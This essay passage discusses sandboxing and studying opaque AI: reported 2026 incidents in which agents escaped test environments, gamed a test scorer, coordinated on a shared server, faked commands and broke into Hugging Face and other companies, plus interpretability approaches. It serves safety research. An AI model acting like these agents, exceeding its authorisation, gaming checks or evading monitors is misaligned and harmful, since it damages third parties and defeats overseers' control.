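One reading of these findings is that more capable searchers are exposing flaws that were there all along, so people should expect still more capable systems to find others. Another is that defenders can use the same searchers to find and fix flaws before anyone else can exploit them. Holley takes the second view, saying in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* that the defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all". Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to gain the advantage in the long run, after a difficult transition.

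Both readings fit the evidence, and the second is more promising for a research sandbox than for most software. The people running a sandbox can postpone the study until they have installed every fix, whereas a bank can't easily close until its software is safe. They also don't have to persuade millions of users to update. They can patch open-source programs themselves without waiting for the maintainers, though they may have to rely on manufacturers to fix processors and firmware.

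They can also remove features. In October, Anthropic's Claude flagged 493 security issues across 25 open-source projects. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that these included protections that had been off without any warning. The aim was to shrink the attack surface, the parts of a program that an attacker can reach. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake: "Attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works." Removing a feature also removes any undiscovered flaws in it, which is very useful when the keepers don't trust their own search.

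Holley is right that a program has a finite number of defects, but it's hard to know when to stop searching without knowing how many are left. We can estimate this roughly from the overlap between two searches, as ecologists do for fish in a lake. Suppose one searcher finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second searcher found half of the first one's flaws, so if it also found half of all flaws, there are about 100 in total. Together they found 80, which leaves about 20.

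That estimate assumes that the flaws are equally easy to find and that the searchers work independently. If there were another 40 flaws that neither searcher could find, the counts would be the same, but 60 flaws would remain instead of 20. Two models with similar training probably overlook many of the same flaws. A high rate of rediscovery may therefore mean that few flaws are left, or only that few are left that models of that kind can find.

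### Who audits the box?

Mozilla fixed 22 flaws in Firefox after searching with Opus 4.6, and might have thought the browser was in good shape if it had stopped there. Mythos Preview then found 271 more. Some of these may have been in newer code, but if nearly all were present during the earlier search, Opus 4.6 had helped Mozilla find less than 8% of the combined total. Even if Mythos Preview found nothing more, a later model might still find flaws it had missed.

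Researchers therefore can't rule out the flaws that a system could find unless they have an auditor about as good as that system. If a new system outperforms all earlier ones, the only such auditor may be another copy of it, in which case researchers would have to run the system before knowing whether that is safe.

The keepers could try having each model audit a sandbox for a slightly better one. This might work if each improvement were small and they could measure it in advance. The jump to Mythos Preview was large and unplanned. Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic had not specifically trained it for this, and says the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A month earlier, the company was describing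 its best public model as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

An auditor this capable may also need containing. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public in April because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It first gave access to about 50 partners, then added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). These restrictions were meant to stop people misusing the model, so they are not evidence that it would try to escape on its own. But an auditor needs somewhere to run, tools to test the software and a channel for its reports. Carlini and colleagues ran theirs in containers, which depend on a kernel, and kernels were among the software in which it was finding flaws.

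The AI auditing the sandbox might be opaque too. If it reports no flaws, the people running the sandbox cannot easily tell whether it found none or found one and left it out. Using several auditors from different developers would help, since one may report a flaw that another omits. Weaker models that people understand better are also worth using, since fixing any real flaw they find leaves one fewer for the AI in the sandbox to exploit. But if they find no flaws, that is only weak evidence that a stronger system would find none.

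## What happened when AI models got out of test environments in 2026?

Several AI companies learned in 2026 that their sandboxes had flaws after models got out through them. The most serious case was at OpenAI. In July, during a cybersecurity test, its models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until a week after the break-in ended.

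### How OpenAI missed the break-in

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and must build a working attack that uses it. The agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off, so everyone else's safety depended mostly on the sandbox.

The agents had no direct internet connection but needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal server running Artifactory, a commercial product that supplies software packages. This was partly a security measure, since the agents would otherwise have had to contact public sites. It also made containment depend on Artifactory being secure, because the agents could reach the server and the server could reach the internet.

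The first incidents happened in training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and at one point it tried and failed to break into Artifactory. Four days later another agent was missing a file and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Agents in separate sandboxes found notes like this and began writing their own, using the server as a message board. They could do this without exploiting a vulnerability because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials.

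By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI reports that one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around that time, but agents were still sending requests to outside addresses through the server in June.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used a previously unknown vulnerability to make themselves administrators of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and correctly concluded that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

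The agents then used the server so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. Responders investigated, found that agents had administrator control, and took the server offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the paths that the agents had exploited, and told the manufacturer about the vulnerability. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Responders had identified the agents' message board in June, but the leaders of incident response still didn't know about it or see why it mattered that agents were communicating.

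These repairs dealt with the flaws OpenAI knew about, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents got through using a vulnerability that nobody had known about.

The events of 9 July illustrate how layers of containment can fail together. An agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and that night a second agent independently did the same. The second agent tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got around those controls through a flaw in Artifactory, a service the agents were allowed to use.

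Between 10 and 13 July, agents collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. They used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the workers that process the company's datasets and to download four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its models were involved.

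Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its own infrastructure, but at first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

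That was eight weeks after agents had first reached the internet. OpenAI's monitoring had partly worked. Staff noticed something important in May, June and early July, but each time they treated it as a smaller problem than it was. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but it is much easier to design a monitor that would catch an incident once you have studied it.

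### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI brought in outside investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

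The models were trying to cheat on the test. Many had a task that could not be done as intended, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not lead to a working attack. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of ExploitGym's 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. They worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool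 it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

METR examined the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It judged that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR thinks learning about the scorer mattered more than finding solutions, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The Decoder, however, describes the aim as stealing solutions.

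Agents often recognised that they didn't have permission for what they were doing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Of the few that held back, one refused to take part because the activity looked malicious, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the rest of the attack. Of 533 agents already using the board, more than 90% soon joined in.

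Some agents also took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, or considered ending their runs early, so that other agents could learn from the results. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were trying to preserve themselves or get free. It also means the sandboxes had a weakness that researchers would miss if they tested one agent at a time. METR found that the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent probably could not have, even with much more time.

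The containment failed to keep the agents in, and it also failed to stop them from interfering with the researchers' observations. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked commands, where the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes that METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. Greenblatt says the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, as when one submitted malicious code with a misleading description. Still, METR couldn't rule out having missed subtler fakes.

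The investigation had serious limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They were not asked whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model made mistakes and was one of the two involved in the attack. METR did not catch it lying, but was not confident of being able to. The quoted reasoning and the approximate numbers of agents are therefore more reliable than the breakdown of their motives.

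### Anthropic's test machines were online

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

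In each test, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access and that it should attack a fictional target. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and neither company noticed until late July. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and they hadn't noticed either.

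The review missed a fourth incident because the AI agents Anthropic used to search the transcripts overlooked a batch from machines that had also been online. Staff found the incident in August while preparing material for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In one incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, took credentials and got into a database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour before PyPI removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In a third, the test automatically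 shut down an internal research model's target after 24 hours. The model went looking for the target and broke into unrelated companies' systems.

Anthropic said in July that the models had mistaken real companies for part of the exercise because they had been told they were in a simulation. In September it said this explanation had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The models had seen plenty of evidence that the targets were real, and had either explained it away or carried on regardless.

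Mythos 5 was the worst case. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. It took the 2026 date on the computers' clocks as proof that the environment was staged.

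Researchers also replayed parts of the run with changes. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to admit that it might do harm, but not significantly less likely to go ahead. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated outright that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when placed just before its next action, but only 40% when placed three turns earlier. The model's recent actions seem to have made it more likely to continue.

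The internal research model had looked more reassuring because it stopped once it recognised the name of a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the instructions instead included a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model took it every time within four turns of losing its target. Here, as at OpenAI, some of the danger came from giving a very persistent model an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up.

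These models treated the real world as a test and behaved worse, which is roughly the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. Telling a model that nothing around it is real therefore has a drawback, because if the containment fails, the model already has an excuse to ignore the harm it does.

### How the cases differ

Other companies had similar problems. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access (CTV News, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed that the break-ins had happened during testing (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Irregular blamed its own part in the incidents on "human oversight" (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says 'human oversight'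 responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*).

The problem in AISI's test of Mythos 5 was different, because the model misused internet access that AISI had given it on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out. The cases whose causes are clearest fall into three groups:

| Cause | Cases | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown vulnerability | OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in July | The package server had flaws that its keepers and its maker did not know about |
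| Misconfiguration | Anthropic's four incidents and Meta's | Machines that should have been offline were online |
| Restriction worked around | OpenAI's message board and AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Agents used access that people had given them for purposes that those people had not allowed |

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) makes much the same distinction between OpenAI's case and the configuration errors behind Anthropic's and Meta's. Anthropic's and Meta's models needed no sophisticated method to get out because they had an open connection. Anthropic says its three original incidents involved only basic attacks, such as exploiting weak passwords.

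This does not apply to every case, because OpenAI's own account describes a skilled intrusion. Between 26 June and 13 July, agents exploited at least four previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory. They combined these with stolen credentials and outside services, and two of the agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.

Even so, ordinary faults helped the agents a lot. On 19 July, agents broke out of a container at OpenAI through an already public flaw in the Linux kernel. In another run that day, agents regained administrator access to Artifactory with secret keys that earlier agents had left where anyone on the server could read them. The previously unknown vulnerabilities also seem to have been within human understanding, since OpenAI and the manufacturer reproduced them and checked the patches. Like the flaws that Mythos Preview found in browsers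 and operating systems, they were probably ones that people could have found but hadn't. OpenAI compares the agents to a coordinated team of human attackers, but faster and more persistent.

Misconfigurations may also be more common than sandbox breakouts. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found no model that had broken through the sandbox boundary to reach outside resources without permission. Anthropic did find that models had exploited several misconfigurations, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

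### What this means for a more capable system

None of these models was a superintelligence. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The two models are about the same size, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. This isn't a controlled comparison, since OpenAI did not publish how many agents of each kind it had started, but it does suggest that persistence and numbers can make up for some lack of ability. OpenAI was running at least tens of thousands of agents, some of them for days, and one agent that found a way out could tell the others, so a threat model that considers only the ability of a single agent is incomplete.

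The incidents also strengthen the argument that a system may have a reason to leave its sandbox whatever its goals are. *The AGI Containment Problem* gave the hypothetical example of a system breaking out of a video game to get a higher score. OpenAI's agents actually broke into another company while looking for a way to pass a test. The internet was useful to them for that purpose, as were the message board and the stolen credentials, and they were not trying to escape for its own sake. Anthropic likewise found no sign that its models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they were doing. Much of this evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which can leave things out, but their actions fit it well.

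A model may also learn to look for ways out before anyone begins to study it. OpenAI found that agents sometimes earned rewards in training for solving tasks by getting into parts of the system they weren't supposed to touch. In one of the runs that produced the research model, such probing became more common as training went on. The model had also trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. So even if researchers build an excellent sandbox for a finished model, the model may already have practised getting out of a weaker one.

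For anyone planning to contain a superintelligence, the most worrying part is probably that the people responsible for containing these models failed to notice the escapes. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages and crashed a server, and mostly made no effort to hide from people. A system trying to avoid attention would presumably be harder to catch. Automated monitors can also miss an escape. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated, so it raised no alarm. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety if nobody has looked carefully. Until 23 July, Anthropic could have said that it knew of no case in which Claude had broken into a real company during a test, although four had already occurred.

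On the other hand, the companies built these environments to run huge numbers of tests conveniently, and ordinary care would have prevented much of the harm. Someone could have checked whether Irregular's machines were online, or stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June. Researchers studying a single opaque system could be far more cautious, and they may not need thousands of agents or a shared server. The incidents are better evidence of how AI companies were running their sandboxes than of how good a sandbox can be. More care might not have revealed the unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory, but OpenAI could have avoided them by not using it, and has since removed it from the environment.

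## Is it safer to read a model than to run it?

Reading a model is safer than running it, but at present it reveals much less. The models that got out of test environments in 2026 were all running as agents, with tools and a task to finish. Researchers who only want to know how an opaque system works can give it far less, and can even study its parameter file without running it.

There are roughly three degrees of exposure, and each adds to the risks of the one above it in this table:

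| Degree of exposure | What researchers can learn | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters: nobody runs the network | Its size and structure, and what changed between versions, but rarely what the numbers mean | The protection of the file, and the software that opens it |
| Recorded runs: researchers choose the inputs and save the internal activity | Which inputs activate which parts, and which parts cause which outputs | The processors, the recording and analysis software, and the judgement of the people who read the results |
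| Agent runs: the network acts through tools | What the system does over many steps when it can choose its own methods | The sandbox, the network rules, every service the agent may contact, and the monitoring |

A stored network cannot notice a flaw in its surroundings, however capable it would be if somebody ran it. People might steal the file or run it without permission, but those are familiar security problems, and the network's intelligence doesn't make the file easier to steal.

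A file of parameters is very hard to interpret, partly because many different sets of parameters produce exactly the same behaviour, as Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Opening the AI black box*. Suppose one part of a network passes on a number and the next part multiplies it by 6. If the first part passed on twice that number and the next part multiplied it by 3, the output would be the same. In the simplest networks they studied, a list of internal numbers h can become Ah, where A is any reversible way of mixing the numbers, as long as the surrounding weights change to match. Training starts from random values and arrives at one of these equivalent versions more or less by chance, so the weights look like noise even if the network does something simple.

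In a recorded run the network does compute, and its results reach software and people. But it has no tools, and it gets no information about its effects unless the researchers feed the results back to it. OpenAI's agents and Thompson's evolutionary search both relied on feedback. Exploiting a flaw in the recording software without it sounds very hard, though nobody can say how hard it would be for a superintelligence.

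The length of the run matters too. A language model writing a long answer reads its own earlier words, so it can reason over thousands of steps. Researchers can instead stop it after a single pass through its layers, which leaves much less room for planning. This limit may be weakening, since Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

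### Microscopes instead of agents

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, has suggested using neural networks to learn about the world rather than to act on it. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety, described the idea in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, after long exchanges with Olah. A network that predicts a body of data well must have learned a good deal about it. Researchers could look inside the network to find out what it had learned, and people would then decide how to use that knowledge. Nick Cammarata, another interpretability researcher, named this approach "microscope AI."

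A microscope differs from an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. In Olah's example, Google Translate gives you a translation when used as an oracle, but as a microscope it would give you access to all the knowledge of languages it uses to translate. The difference matters for containment because an oracle might choose its answers to influence whoever reads them. A predictor's internal numbers exist because they helped it to predict, so they are less likely to mislead a reader, at least if the network has not learned to anticipate one.

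Hubinger turned the idea into a two-step plan in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Researchers first train a predictive network and use interpretability tools to check that it isn't performing optimisation, meaning a search for the action or plan that best serves some goal. If they find any, they stop. Otherwise they use the tools to learn what the network knows.

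Prediction and optimisation may be impossible to separate so neatly. A network that predicts strong chess players' moves probably has to work out which moves are good, and that already involves some search. Hubinger expects much the same of any world model that can identify the best action for someone in a given situation. Even if researchers could separate the two in principle, a network might start optimising and become deceptive before their tools detected it. Hubinger also cites a theoretical argument by Paul Christiano that perfect prediction might involve deceptive optimisation, but it concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could run, so it may not apply to real networks.

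Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and put more hope in using interpretability to check systems before their release. Competition matters less to researchers who want to understand one system safely, but it affects which system they have to study. AI companies have since built mostly agents, so the opaque system that most needs studying will probably have been an agent already. Researchers would then be applying the second half of Hubinger's plan to a network that never went through the first half.

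### From a network to a program

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose replacing the network altogether. They argue that neural networks are so useful because they learn well. A small change to a network's parameters makes a small change to its output, so training can improve the network in small steps, which isn't possible with Python programs. But once the network has learned an algorithm, it is only one of many ways to run it, and conventional software might be just as fast.

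Their plan is therefore to let a network discover the algorithm, have AI rewrite it as ordinary code with a machine-checkable proof that the code meets a specification, and run only the code. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. If this worked, nobody would need to give the opaque network any tools or connect it to anything. The plan depends first on whether anyone can extract the algorithm from the network, and then on how much such proofs can guarantee.

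One way to extract a network's knowledge is to have the network explain itself. People can sometimes do this, as when a physicist who can catch a ball also writes down the equation for its path. But Tegmark and Omohundro point out that humans are the only species that does it fairly well, so an AI may need to be at least as intelligent as an AGI before it can turn all its knowledge into code. In that case, this method would become available only after somebody had built an AGI, which some researchers say would be too late.

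They also suggest giving the job to a second AI with full access to the first one's parameters and activity, so that the first doesn't have to understand itself. However, the second AI has to be capable enough to understand the first, which brings back the problem of finding an auditor that is both capable and trustworthy. The proof helps because it is valid no matter who wrote it, but it shows only that the code meets the specification, not that the code contains everything the network knew.

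Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues automated the conversion of very small neural networks into code. They first trained the smallest network they could find that did a task perfectly. These networks process a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward as memory. The method runs each network on its training data, records the memory at every step, and simplifies the weights by undoing some of their random mixing. Then it looks for patterns in the memory.

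When the task was to add two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states of the memory fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turned out to be the digit to write down and the carry. In other tasks the memory held whole numbers, and its states lay on a regular grid. For instance, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are each 0.2 more than a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. After decoding the memory, the method can write a table that gives the next state for every state and input. It then searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python program.

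For binary addition, the program used the ordinary method of adding column by column and carrying. The researchers used a proof tool to show that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, including untested ones, though they had to do part of the work by hand.

However, a program produced this way can still be hard to understand. One network had learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplifying step, the method produced a program whose variables started at values like 198 and 483 and were repeatedly added to and subtracted from each other, and hardly anyone would guess from reading it what it was for. With the simplifying step, the program just stored five numbers and added them.

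The extraction method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but failed on 13 that the extraction method solved. The method extracted addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, and it failed on some tasks because the networks stored information as continuous quantities instead of distinct states. The researchers had already dropped any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, and no network needed a memory of more than 81 numbers.

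So researchers can turn a network into code, at least for short, exact calculations. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) extends this work to attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate one word to another. But much of what a language model can do, such as recognising sarcasm, may not reduce to a short program.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The small networks rediscovered things people already knew. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for knowledge that was new to people. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human.

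Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers recorded the network's activity along the line of play it preferred and along worse lines that it rejected. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity in the preferred line and z⁻ the activity in a rejected one. Such a v may represent something that AlphaZero was trying to bring about. With the inequality reversed, it may represent something that AlphaZero was trying to avoid.

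To find the useful candidates, the researchers showed examples of each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games. Under 2% of the original candidates remained.

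Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Of the 13 concepts tested, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

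Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems about right. The study had four players and no comparison group, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Some of it may have come from players learning to expect moves that look unnatural, or from easier puzzles the second time.

The method gave the grandmasters a set of examples. It doesn't describe a concept in words, and the researchers admit that their own descriptions may not capture the concept fully. Examples are good enough for chess, where players can learn from them and then see whether they win more games. They would be much less useful to someone who needs to know whether a system has a dangerous capability. The method also keeps only what a student can learn from a few examples, so it reveals little about knowledge that is harder to teach.

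A superintelligence may have a lot of knowledge like that. Olah expected networks' concepts to become clearer as the networks approached human ability, and then to stay crisp but become increasingly alien. Chess provides some evidence for this. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the network contained many human concepts, although it had never seen a human game. But in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers behind its best play.

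### How much can researchers read in late 2026?

Olah believed people could eventually translate a whole network into code they could understand, even if the code was as long as the Linux kernel. Anthropic's interpretability team once had a similar aim, to explain its models' mechanisms completely by breaking them into parts people could interpret. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and Anthropic had more urgent uses for the team, such as catching misbehaviour during training and finding out why its models had broken into real systems. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

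Interpretability is still making progress, though. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text, whereas earlier tools produced output that was itself hard to read. Lindsey says that some of the monitors Anthropic uses on its models now rely on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

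Another current tool, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts from a model's middle layers by averaging over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activity and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. It recovers the steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but the discarded data might include something important.

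Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic and thinks researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Many researchers came to believe networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were.

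Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and not everyone is convinced, as the title of The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* suggests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but regrets that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to AI companies' own models, because their designs are secret. If Cammarata is right, reading a network will be much easier than most people expected. Researchers would still have to work out what the neurons do together, even if they knew what each one does.

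One way to measure how much an explanation leaves out is to substitute it for what it explains. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, discussed this test for sparse autoencoders, which redescribe a network's activity as a combination of simpler features. If the description were complete, the model should work equally well with it. Bushnaq estimated that replacing the activity at one layer usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is two years old and covers one kind of tool, but it shows how much an apparently successful explanation can miss.

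Even a good score on this test would not show that a system is safe, because the test measures average performance. If a network behaves dangerously on one input in a million, an explanation that omits this behavior would still be right 99.9999% of the time.

### Most reading involves running

Nearly all of these results came from running a network. Michaud and colleagues had to record their network's memory before they could simplify it. Schut and colleagues needed AlphaZero's activity and its search. The tool that turns a model's activity into text can't work until the model processes something.

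In principle, researchers could work out a network's response to any input from its parameters alone, but they would have to carry out its calculations, which is the same as running it. A program that works out how three layers respond to a sentence has run those three layers. Researchers could therefore study a few layers or neurons at a time and never run the whole system. It's unclear how much they would learn, particularly if the abilities they care about depend on many parts working together.

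Recorded runs can still be much safer than the tests that went wrong in 2026, because they need no connection to anything outside. Researchers who can tolerate long waits may not even need graphics processors, whose complexity worried Babcock and colleagues. They can also copy the recordings to a separate machine and analyze them there. A flaw in the processor or the recording software could still matter, but this setup would have far fewer places where a flaw could occur.

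### Training comes first

A researcher who only reads stored parameters avoids running the finished network. But training already involved running the network many times, so if running it is dangerous, the danger began before the study.

How much exposure this involved depends on the training. A network that learns only to predict text needs no tools or internet access. Its training is close to a long series of recorded runs, though with constant feedback, and is roughly what Hubinger's plan requires. But AI companies often then train their models as agents, which involves much more exposure. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during such training.

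Hubinger's plan deals with this by checking the network while it trains. The check has to work while the network's abilities are changing, and it has to catch optimisation early. Checking during training can also make the inspection tools unreliable. Olah and his co-authors once suggested giving a network feedback on how it reaches its decisions, as well as on the decisions themselves, but warned that the network might then learn to fool the people inspecting it. Stopping training when something looks wrong puts less pressure on the network to fool inspectors than rewarding it for passing their checks. However, if researchers stop, change something and restart often enough, they may end up choosing a network whose faults their tools can't detect.

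Before deciding how much to expose themselves to a finished system, researchers should find out how it was trained. They need to know what it could access during training and whether anyone shaped it using the same interpretability tools that the researchers now rely on.

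## Can the information taken out do harm itself?

Information can do harm after it leaves a sandbox, because people act on it. A recorded run on a disconnected computer gives the network no tools, but researchers still read the results and decide what to do next. If they run code the network produced, or believe a false answer about whether the network is safe, it has affected the world without exploiting any flaw in the containment.

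Researchers can't avoid this risk by letting no information out, because then they would learn nothing. This is why Chalmers called a truly leakproof simulated world "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI is useful or interesting to us only if it affects us, and even watching it lets information out.

Chalmers then argued that the people who build such a world will presumably have some way to give the AI more access to ours, so its confinement depends on a human decision, and anything that influences that decision could let it out. An AI that could talk to its keepers might tell them about all the diseases it could cure. Even if they only watched it, an AI that knew something about human psychology might behave in whatever way made them want to release it. He concluded that keepers must also stop information from getting in, and that even then a superintelligence that wanted to escape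 almost certainly would.

The first part of this is hard to dispute. The last part depends on how much influence a mind can have through limited contact with the outside world, and Chalmers had little evidence about that. He also thought virtual worlds were worth using with early systems, which people might be able to observe for a while without losing control.

### Ways out through the answers

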